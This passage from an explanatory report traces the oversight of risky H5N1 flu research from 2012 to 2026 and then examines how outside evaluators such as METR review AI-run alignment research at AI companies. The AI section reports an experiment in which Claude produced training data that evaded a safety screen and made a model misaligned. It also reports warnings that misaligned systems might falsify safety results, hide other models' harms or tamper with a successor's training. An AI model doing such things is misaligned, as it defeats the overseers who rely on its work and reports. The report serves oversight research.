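Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's, then complained to the NIH in a letter that soon leaked. He wrote that officials had designed the agenda "to produce the outcome that occurred", and objected that the outside experts who addressed the board ran laboratories doing the same type of work (MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues*). The board had heard how the papers could help people monitor H5N1, but nobody had briefed it on how well monitoring worked (CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*).

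The NIH denied that it had sought any particular result and said the board's task had been to judge the revised papers, not to reconsider its earlier advice (CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*). The missing briefing may not have mattered much, since the minority's published reasons include the weakness of monitoring. A more serious problem was that officials had in effect ruled out censored versions, so members had to choose between full publication and none (Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*). Some of the twelve might have preferred censored versions, which they had all supported in December.

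The US government accepted the new advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, after commissioning its own assessment of the risks and benefits, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. *Science* had expected both papers to appear in mid-March, so the reviews delayed Kawaoka's by roughly two months and Fouchier's by roughly three. *Nature*'s editors also decided not to consider removing key details from any future paper.

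The board had urged the government to develop a way to share sensitive results with selected people, because it expected more papers that would require it. Research is still difficult to control at the publication stage. In September 2025 publishers and editors were still discussing how to assess papers and handle sensitive data, according to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* (2025).

### A licence to publish

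Only the Dutch government used a legal power that could have stopped publication. EU rules on exporting goods and technology with military uses cover H5 bird flu viruses and the technical information needed to produce them. Emailing a paper from Rotterdam to *Science* in the United States could therefore count as an export. In March 2012 Dutch ministers said that Fouchier needed a permit, which the government could refuse.

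Fouchier called this censorship and at first planned to publish without an export permit, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. The maximum penalty was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. After officials had met scientists and security experts behind closed doors in The Hague, he gave in and applied for a permit on 24 April, as GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012) reports. The government granted it three days later. Its explanation cited the US board's favourable advice, so the board's vote influenced the only binding decision even though the vote itself was advisory.

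The Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the permit requirement in court. The export rules exempt basic research and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier claimed both exemptions. In September 2013 a district court rejected both claims. The judges reasoned that *Science* would not have wanted the paper if it contained nothing new, and that making an airborne virus was a practical goal. They also held that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic.

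To justify the danger, Fouchier had stressed that the work would help to prevent or treat bird flu, but emphasizing its practical uses weakened his claim to be doing basic research. Van der Bruggen noticed that Fouchier described the work differently at different times.

In mid-2015 an appeal court dismissed the case without deciding whether the work was basic research. Fouchier had applied for and received a permit, so he had suffered no loss for the court to remedy. The court added that the district court should not have considered the case either. According to van der Bruggen, most people concerned assumed that the permit rule still applied, but there was no longer a valid judgment to confirm it.

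The Dutch government could require a permit for sending information outside the EU, but this power was poorly suited to the problem. It did not control whether anyone did the experiment. Van der Bruggen thought a Dutch scientist who published in a Dutch journal might not formally need a permit, even though readers worldwide could see the paper within minutes. Enemark objects that the government could only refuse a permit or allow full publication, although nobody could reliably measure the risks or the benefits. He proposes a third option, a permit to send the results to a list of named recipients.

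The Royal Netherlands Academy proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult from the funding stage onwards. The commission would have expertise in security and politics that most biologists lack. The government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying that its own offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen replied that those offices were not independent of the government.

### How the pause ended

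The February meeting called for a qualified group to define safety standards for further work. In July the WHO issued a single page of guidance. The WHO's *Guidance for adoption of appropriate risk control measures to conduct safe research* (2012) describes the consultation with scientific bodies and experts that preceded it as informal.

CIDRAP News' *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies* (2012) summarises the six points of the WHO guidance. Only laboratories that met "the appropriate biosafety level" and recognised management standards should consider using the altered viruses, and national authorities should approve and supervise them. Laboratories that could not control the risks should "refrain" from this work. The guidance left each country to choose its own precautions and, unlike the Asilomar statement, did not specify the containment level each kind of experiment needed.

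Countries reached different decisions about laboratory safety requirements. Fouchier and Kawaoka had worked in enhanced biosafety level 3 laboratories, but Canada decided to require level 4, the highest. The United States and Japan had not settled their rules by January 2013.

On 23 January forty researchers declared the pause over, a year and three days after it began. They wrote that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others", and that scientists should not restart where the authorities had not yet decided on conditions for the work. According to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), Fouchier planned to resume within weeks the part of his work that the NIH did not fund, while Kawaoka had to wait for the US government's decision. In WFDD's *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research*, Fouchier asked "how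 long do you want us to wait?" and said the American decision might take another one, two or three years.

### Too long or too short?

Some evidence supported the view that the pause was unnecessary. The US board found that both groups worked under rigorous safety conditions, and participants at the Geneva meeting heard of no safety breaches in storing the viruses. Kawaoka argued that a natural pandemic was the larger danger. "The greater risk is not doing research," he said, according to Live Science's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume* (2013). Richard Webby, who attended the Geneva meeting and signed the letter ending the pause, thought the main lesson was that scientists should explain the benefits of such work earlier.

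A good safety record at two laboratories does not show that the work would be safe elsewhere. Osterholm trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka and wanted their research to continue, but he worried that less careful laboratories might copy it. "All we have to do is be wrong once," he told CIDRAP News, published by the research centre he directed.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the end of the pause "premature and irresponsible". Nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits, and the meetings had relied on hand-picked panels and scientists with a stake in the work. A *Nature* editorial agreed that an independent analysis was still missing, and suggested that the formal risk assessments used in the nuclear industry could have improved the debate. But it credited the pause with closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of the precautions.

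The researchers based their decision to end the pause on a criterion from the Geneva meeting, which had said the pause should last until the authorities settled the conditions for further work. They applied this criterion one country at a time. It required officials to finish setting conditions, but it set no limit on the risk. Applying it country by country also made little sense for a virus that could cross borders. If an altered virus escaped from a laboratory whose government had approved the work, it could infect people in countries that had not approved it.

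Scientists would have struggled to agree on a numerical limit in 2012 because they had little data on how the viruses would behave in people. They later disagreed widely about the chance of a laboratory accident. An independent panel could still have decided whether the evidence justified restarting the research, and a year was long enough to appoint one. The Geneva participants had asked for a further meeting on the wider scientific and social questions. The WHO scheduled it for 26 to 28 February 2013, a month after the researchers declared the pause over.

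## Did the 2012 pause lead to lasting control of such research?

The 2012 pause led to tighter rules in the United States, but not to international control. The American government, which had paid for both H5N1 experiments, stopped funding similar work in 2014, resumed in 2017 and stopped again in 2025. On 28 July 2026 it released a policy that bans federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. The WHO has issued advice, but it has no power to stop this research or to inspect the laboratories that do it.

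### The 2014 pause

The second American pause followed a run of accidents. In the summer of 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. It then admitted that one of its laboratories had shipped a supposedly mild bird flu virus contaminated with H5N1. Around the same time, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made assurances about containment harder to believe.

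In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more dangerous or more transmissible through the air in mammals. Flu researchers had imposed the 2012 pause on themselves and decided when to end it, but the government decided when this one began and ended. It also ordered a study of risks and benefits, which critics had said was missing in 2013.

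### Once in 1,000 years, or once in 33 billion?

By then scientists were openly disputing how likely an accident was. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby based their estimate on American records of dangerous microbes in biosafety level 3 laboratories. The records showed four infections among laboratory workers in about 2,000 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year.

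Lipsitch and Inglesby then used models of how outbreaks grow to estimate a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one worker infected with an easily spread flu virus would start a pandemic. Multiplying this by the yearly chance of an infection in one laboratory, 0.002, gives a yearly chance of a pandemic between one in 10,000 and slightly over one in 1,000. Ten laboratories working for ten years would therefore have roughly a 1 to 10 per cent chance of causing a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the expected deaths at between 2,000 and 1.4 million for each laboratory-year, depending mainly on how lethal the virus was.

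Ron Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that these figures did not apply to his laboratory. His staff were vaccinated against H5N1 and handled the viruses inside sealed cabinets kept at low pressure, and the hospital had antiviral drugs and quarantine rooms ready. Fouchier concluded that, with such precautions, his work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

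| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory considered | An average American laboratory at biosafety level 3 | His own laboratory in Rotterdam |
| Basis for the chance of infection | Recorded infections with all kinds of dangerous microbes | Past records, reduced to allow for his extra precautions |
| Stopping an infection from spreading | Models of outbreaks, giving a 5 to 60 per cent chance of a pandemic | Vaccination, drugs and quarantine make spread much less likely |
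| Chance of a pandemic per year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 in 33 billion |

The two results differ by a factor of between three million and 33 million. Part of the gap comes from the choice of laboratory. Fouchier was right that his was safer than average, and that the American infections came from other microbes. But a safer laboratory can't account for most of a gap that large. To reduce even the lower American figure to his, the extra precautions would have to prevent all but one in three million of the remaining accidents. That is like adding six or seven safeguards that fail independently, each of which stops nine accidents in ten.

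Safeguards do fail together. Nobody at the CDC knew that its vial of mild bird flu contained H5N1, and another laboratory discovered the mistake after chickens died. Quarantine and antiviral drugs help only if someone realises that an exposure has happened. The reasoning about flawed safety arguments that Ord and colleagues applied to colliders also raises the risk estimate here. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that some shared weakness makes the Rotterdam laboratory no safer than an average one. Even using the lower American figure, the risk is then at least 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or one in 100 million a year, about 300 times what Fouchier calculated.

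Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is also rough, because it relies on four infections, none of them with flu, and gives a very wide range for the chance of spread. Fouchier's clean record does not refute it, though, since at 0.2 per cent a year a laboratory would expect one infection every 500 years on average. Their figure seems a reasonable guide to the risk if many laboratories took up the work, which Michael Osterholm worried about in 2013. Fouchier's figure is not believable as a probability, even for one very careful laboratory.

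The decision depended on which estimate was right. Kent's test for a collider was whether people would accept the expected number of deaths if those deaths were certain to happen. By that test, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 2,000 deaths a year, would be clearly unacceptable unless the research saved at least as many lives. Fouchier's probability gives well under one expected death a year, even for a pandemic that killed a billion people.

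### A study without a probability

The NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, about $1.1 million for the study of risks and benefits. The firm's report, completed in 2016, ran to more than 1,000 pages but did not settle the argument. Its analysts found the data on human error in biology laboratories too poor to predict how often accidents would infect someone, so they mostly compared altered viruses with unaltered ones. The comparison showed which experiments would add most to the risk, but not whether the total risk was tolerable.

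Funding resumed in December 2017 under a new review framework. The framework relied on funding agencies to refer their own projects to a panel at the US health department if they thought the work was likely to create a highly virulent and highly transmissible pathogen. The agencies referred only a handful. The department did not publish the reviewers' names. By early 2019 the panel had approved further work by Kawaoka and Fouchier.

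In May 2024, a new policy combined the rules for gain-of-function research with those for other dual-use research and covered more microbes. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave it an A minus for being clearer than the old guidance, though he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

The 2024 policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). The order also called for agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The replacement arrived almost eleven months late, so researchers spent more than a year under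 a suspension with no permanent rules.

### What the 2026 policy forbids

The new rules are in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. The policy applies to any biological agent and starts from what an experiment might do, whereas earlier policies relied largely on lists of microbes.

Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two conditions. The first is that it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

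1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
2. disrupting a useful immune response or the effect of a vaccine
3. making the agent resist useful drugs or other treatments, or evade detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or reviving an agent that is extinct or eradicated

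The second condition is that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences". Examples include an outbreak that hospitalizes so many people that the health system stops working properly, and serious losses of trade in farm products.

Federal agencies may not fund research, at home or abroad, that meets both conditions. The ferret experiments of 2011 would almost certainly have met them, because both groups set out to make a dangerous bird virus spread between mammals. Under the 2017 framework, the government could approve such work if it judged the benefits large enough.

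Taken literally, the fifth outcome covers adapting a human virus to infect laboratory mice, a routine way to test treatments. Most such work is presumably allowed because it does not meet the second condition, that the research would endanger society, but reviewers have to judge this without a numerical limit. According to a footnote, they should also weigh a project's contribution to medicines and vaccines against its possible harm. This is hard to reconcile with the policy's opening claim that the benefits of some research never justify the risks.

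### From the laboratory to the review body

Before applying for funding, the lead researcher has to decide whether the project meets, or might meet, the definition and sign a statement recording that decision. A designated official at the university or institute then certifies the application. In the H5N1 case, officials recognised the problem only when the papers were ready to publish.

If a project might produce one of the seven outcomes, the researcher and a local committee prepare an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members who understand the science, and none may have a conflict of interest. The policy encourages but does not require institutions to include local residents. If an agency wants to fund the project, the researcher and the committee write a fuller assessment, with a plan for changing the experiment so that it stays outside the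 ban.

The file then goes to a new independent review body, which will serve every federal funding agency. The body should give its recommendation within 90 days where feasible. It can review a project within 30 days if the project responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. Its members must together have expertise in biology, security, law enforcement, ethics and public health, and they must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The 2012 meeting in Geneva, by contrast, included the leaders of both H5N1 studies.

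The body is not independent of the government. The agencies that fund the research set it up, government officials can sit on it, and it only makes recommendations. It should still be less inclined than a single agency to favour that agency's own projects. It must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, without sensitive details, which would at least let outsiders see how often it advises agencies against a project.

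Another weakness of earlier systems was that researchers could avoid review by deciding that their own work was harmless. Berg and his colleagues had noticed in the 1970s that scientists readily did this. The new body may therefore check a random sample of up to 25 per cent of each year's negative declarations. The policy sets no minimum, so a year without any audits would comply.

Researchers must also keep watching for danger once the work begins. Suppose a team studying how a virus escapes antibodies finds that one mutant also spreads much more easily between animals. If the work may now meet the definition of dangerous research, the team must stop immediately and notify its institution and funding agency within 24 hours. If the team fails to recognise or report such a result, the researchers and their institution can both lose their current grants and be barred from federal life sciences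 funding for up to five years. The government can also treat a false declaration as a false claim for payment, which could lead to a lawsuit.

### Is the review body working?

It is not clear that the body exists yet. The policy gave agencies 90 days, until October 2026, to create it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, says the suspension will end only when the body exists and agencies have issued their own guidance. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the affected projects as paused.

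The policy is inconsistent about the timetable for the guidance, giving agencies 180 days in one passage and 120 in another. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) counts 120 days from the July release, which puts the deadline in late November. If agencies have 180 days, projects could remain suspended into January 2027.

In August 2026 the NIH also published a draft biosafety policy to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines, which grew out of the Asilomar conference, and invited comments until 19 October.

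### Private money and computer models

The new policy works through federal grants and contracts, as the NIH guidelines did in 1976. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences has to examine all its research, including projects that someone else pays for, and report any potentially dangerous ones every year. But the ban covers only federal funding. The policy only encourages companies and institutes that take no federal money to adopt similar procedures, with a warning that not doing so may affect their chances of getting federal money later.

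A group of officials will consider how to control privately funded work, and the policy acknowledges that stopping all of it would require new legislation. Members of Congress have introduced several bills on risky research. One of them, the Risky Research Review Act, would create a review board, but it too deals with federal funding. Canada, by contrast, requires a licence to work with dangerous pathogens, whoever pays for the research.

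The policy also does not restrict most purely computational work. A scientist may use software to design a more transmissible virus, unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The ban applies once a proposal includes plans to make the virus. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that officials chose to monitor the combination of AI and biology instead of prohibiting funding for it. This avoids restricting much harmless modelling, but a design can be copied and sent abroad in seconds, and anyone who builds the virus from it may not depend on American grants.

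### Scientists' objections

Many biologists think the definition is too broad. ASM, the main American society of microbiologists, said that stopping research in the listed categories would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, called for spending on safer facilities and better training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members.

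The gap is easy to identify, since earlier reviews depended on agencies referring projects they wanted to fund. The complaint about breadth has better support. In *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly, doctors can treat it, and it is already common in much of the world. Some strains resist many drugs, so certain experiments could be dangerous, but the disease is unlike the sudden pandemic that people feared in 2012. Officials also stopped some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

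Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. Lipsitch, who has argued for stricter control for more than a decade, told *Science* that agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. His criticism is more credible because he wanted a policy of this kind. The wording also supports it, since the definition is vague and has no stated limit, which leaves the decisions to whoever writes the guidance and sits on the review body.

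### Reviewing a laboratory in another country

The WHO meeting of February 2013 produced a report but no rules. The WHO published its most complete advice, the *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*, in September 2022. It covers laboratory safety, laboratory security and the oversight of dual-use research, and sets out what governments, funders, institutions and publishers should each do. Countries may adopt as much of it as they like. Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, including Lipsitch and Inglesby, took the framework as a reminder that many countries still lacked both awareness of the problem and any system for dealing with it (*Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, 2022).

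In May 2024 the WHO's member states passed a resolution urging governments to better manage biological risks in laboratories. A year later they adopted a pandemic agreement that includes laboratory accidents among the dangers countries should work to prevent. The agreement gives the WHO's staff no authority to direct any country's laws or policies. The United States took no part in the final negotiations and left the WHO in January 2026.

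The WHO cannot make a country open a laboratory to investigators. Its advisory group on the origin of Covid-19 asked China for information about laboratories in Wuhan and did not receive it. In June 2025 the group reported that it therefore could not properly investigate the possibility of a laboratory accident or rule it out. The treaty that bans biological weapons also has no inspectors.

Smallpox is an exception. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the virus. A WHO committee reviews proposals for research on it, and WHO teams regularly inspect both sites. Countries accepted these controls after vaccination had eradicated the disease, when very few scientists still needed the virus. Flu viruses, by contrast, circulate everywhere, and many laboratories study them. Even for smallpox, the WHO's authority is narrow. In 2017 it emerged that Canadian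 researchers funded by a drug company had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA bought by mail. Because horsepox is not smallpox, the WHO committee had no power to forbid the work.

Funders have more influence across borders than the WHO does. The NIH could set conditions on the part of Fouchier's work in Rotterdam that it funded, and the 2026 policy requires American agencies to check that a foreign laboratory meets American safety standards before they support it. The policy also prohibits funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, such as China, so American agencies will have no grants there to withdraw, and laboratories there will answer only to their own governments.

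## Who reviews AI-run alignment research now, and what makes it hard to review?

A few small research organisations do most of the outside reviewing, and they work inside AI companies on terms the companies accept. They can publish criticism, but they can't stop a company from relying on alignment research that its own models did. The research is hard to review because it never stops, most of it is secret, and the models under review help produce and check the evidence about themselves.

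### How much of the research AI does

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best public estimate of how much AI has sped up research at a leading company. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

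The main figure comes from an index that combines many tests, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Alignment research has fewer such tasks. Researchers can measure whether a program runs faster, but they have no agreed test of whether a model would stay honest in situations its developers never tried. The estimate is therefore only a rough guide to how much alignment research AI systems do, or how well they do it.

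In mid-2026 people still had to make many of the important judgements. That June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. But the 38 software tasks were not hard enough to show the upper limit of its abilities.

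One published example of AI-run alignment research is *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), by Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested whether safety screening would catch training data that makes a model misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. They told Claude to write such data for a small research model and let it practise against the screen. Given enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed the screen and made the model misaligned. The researchers chose the question, and Claude did much of the work of answering it. The result matters to reviewers because it shows that a company cannot assume AI-written training data is safe just because it passed a screen.

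AI systems also help to judge safety evidence. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, includes Claude's review of the misalignment risk assessment.

### What a reviewer would have to approve

Suppose AI agents run 2,000 experiments on a way of training models to report their own mistakes. A second AI system grades the results, and human researchers read 50 of them. The company wants to use the method on its next model. A reviewer would have to decide whether the method works and whether to trust the second system's grades on the other 1,950 experiments. If the same company trained both systems in similar ways, they may share a flaw. The grading would then provide much less assurance than an independent check, for the reason Ord and colleagues gave about collider safety arguments.

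*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) advises companies not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. It warns that a misaligned system might falsify the results of a safety experiment, put errors into code, or fail to report another model's harmful behaviour. This advice is hard to follow because a company needs evidence that a system is trustworthy, and AI systems produce a growing share of that evidence.

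In 2024, international scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues noted that nobody had settled what would make such approval meaningful. A manager who signs off on a summary written by the AI system has formally approved the work but may know very little about it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems and how they establish that those systems are safe. They think this matters most once AI agents do most of a company's internal research, which they define as the point at which the company would lose more by giving up its AI agents than by dismissing half of its software engineers and researchers.

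### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No outside reviewer has yet had to approve reliance on AI-run alignment research. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research.

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, as of July. METR responded on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher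 risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement, because if models are safe only in that they are too weak to do much damage, the argument loses force each time they improve. Anthropic and the RHIC panel both reached reassuring conclusions, and in each case a critic accepted the conclusion but found that part of the stated argument could not support it.

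On 5 November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the public version of the report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below twofold, and that Anthropic said there it might plausibly have exceeded that. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Anyone who read only the public version would have thought the company was further from twofold than it was.

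The October review had relied on the risk report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but did not use it, and redacted nothing. The terms have since changed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can no longer veto their reports but can still require redactions.

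In METR's November assessment of the research speed-up, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a respectable reason, since faster progress elsewhere could add to the danger. The US biosecurity board reasoned similarly about the H5N1 papers in 2011. But outsiders must then take METR's word for much of the argument. Kent, working outside the field's institutions, found the mistakes in the RHIC report because the panel had published its numbers.

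METR takes no payment for these assessments, though it accepts access to the companies' models and free use of them. Some of its staff come from the companies it reviews. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. This resembles the shortage of disinterested experts in particle physics, although most of the RHIC panel hoped to use the collider's results, while Benton had given up his job at Anthropic.

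### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations as embedded assessors, outside evaluators with standing access inside an AI company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Two of the assessors have published their own accounts: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

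| Assessor | What it examines | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |
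| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial, error and reward | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without pay. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information. Apollo says this does not allow the company to remove a finding only because it is unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions. These terms are better than the ones METR had in June, when it tested the model GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI had not interfered with its conclusions, but warned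 readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Critics say the new access falls well short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Von Arx thinks such conversations matter because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

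The restriction on internal models may be the most important one for alignment research. A company can use a new model for its own research long before releasing it, so the model that most needs review may be one that Transluce cannot write about. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may act on them, but the public won't learn what they were.

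### Pauses, a letter and three state laws

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The biologists who signed the 1974 letter could stop their own experiments, but employees of a large company can't stop its training runs, which is presumably why this letter was addressed to a government.

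By late September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of this training. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. The company has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system or activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

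Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He also says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

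These pauses did delay the companies in a race, but each company decided what to stop and when to start again, and its pause did not bind the others. The 1974 pause covered every laboratory that could do the experiments, and a meeting with outsiders present decided whether to end it.

American states have passed laws that apply whether or not a company volunteers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main requirements:

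- **California**, since January 2026, has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. Its law also protects whistleblowers.
- **New York**, from 1 January 2027, will require published frameworks from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and incident reports within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.
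- **Illinois** has a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will also require an independent audit every year.

The laws rely mainly on disclosure and, in Illinois, on auditors. They do not require a company to ask permission before training a model with methods that AI systems devised.

None of these arrangements is international in the way that the WHO's 2012 meeting was. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, comes closest in practice, because it tests models from American companies before release. METR works with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, but METR tested these without the companies' involvement. Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at Chinese and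 Canadian institutions, drew on a workshop of 20 people from several countries. Their recommendations are not binding, and ask developers to report catastrophic risks to their home governments.

### An experiment without a starting date

A collider's safety review has a natural deadline before the machine's first collisions. Automated alignment research can be introduced gradually, so its review has no such deadline. A company may first let a model write code for safety experiments, then let it design them, and later let it judge the results. A reviewer could find each step acceptable compared with the one before without anyone having approved the whole change.

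The old practice of testing a finished model shortly before release also comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, for example if a misaligned model tampers with the training of its successor. Apollo also argues that how a company monitors its models can matter as much as the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.

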